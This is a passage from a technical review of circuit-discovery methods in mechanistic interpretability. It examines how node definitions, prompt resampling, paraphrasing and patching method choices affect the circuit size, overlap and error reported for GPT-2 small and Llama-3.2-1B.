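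Changing how nodes were defined had a modest effect on circuit size. Sheng and Fu represented each head's query and key inputs first as one kind of node and then as two. With one kind, in one set of models pruned to a fixed loss, circuits contained 20.7% of the available nodes in the 25%-sparse models and 18.5% in the 90%-sparse models. With two kinds, the figures were 17.3% and 17.4%, so the difference almost disappeared. In most comparisons, the groups of models stayed in the same order.

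Preserving the model's behaviour is also a weak test of whether a circuit is the right one. For proofs that combined several rules, Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the relevant simple rules, and the dense model retained 93% of its predictions. When they kept circuits for the wrong rules, it still retained 77%, compared with 30% for random components. They think cues in the shared proof format partly explain this.

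### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the data. When they used exact patching on every edge in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between IOI prompts by about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

This variation is not necessarily an error, because an edge may matter more on some prompts than on others. A share calculated on one prompt describes only that prompt. Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. The variation becomes a problem when a researcher uses one prompt to describe a whole task, or when many edges have averages close to the cut-off for inclusion.

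Méloux and colleagues then tested whole circuits, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They rebuilt each circuit many times from altered sets of prompts. Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
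| Resampled from the original set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling disrupted the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new set of the same size. Something else, perhaps the number of prompts, may have differed between the tests. The paraphrasing average leaves out one of the three tasks, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others.

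Changing the method could make more difference than changing the data. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of the method returned 28 edges and another returned 10. These sizes and the reported overlap of 0.086 imply that the two sets shared only three edges. Their circuit errors were almost the same, 0.19 and 0.20.

The errors are suspiciously uniform, which weakens the evidence that very different circuits can explain a behaviour equally well. Five of the seven versions had an error of exactly 0.20, with between 10 and 23 edges. On IOI, five had an error of 0.69, with between 3 and 12 edges. The choice of edges may have had little effect on the answers in these tests. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the model most of the time, so the differences between them are weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

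The reference point also affected which circuits were found. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate noise level.

Overlap counts every edge equally, but Méloux and colleagues note that a stable core might survive while minor edges change. Two circuits of ten edges that share only three have an overlap of 0.18. If those three edges account for 90% of the absolute total in both circuits, the overlap makes the explanations look much less similar than they are. To check for this, a researcher would have to record each edge's share on every resample as well as whether the edge survived.
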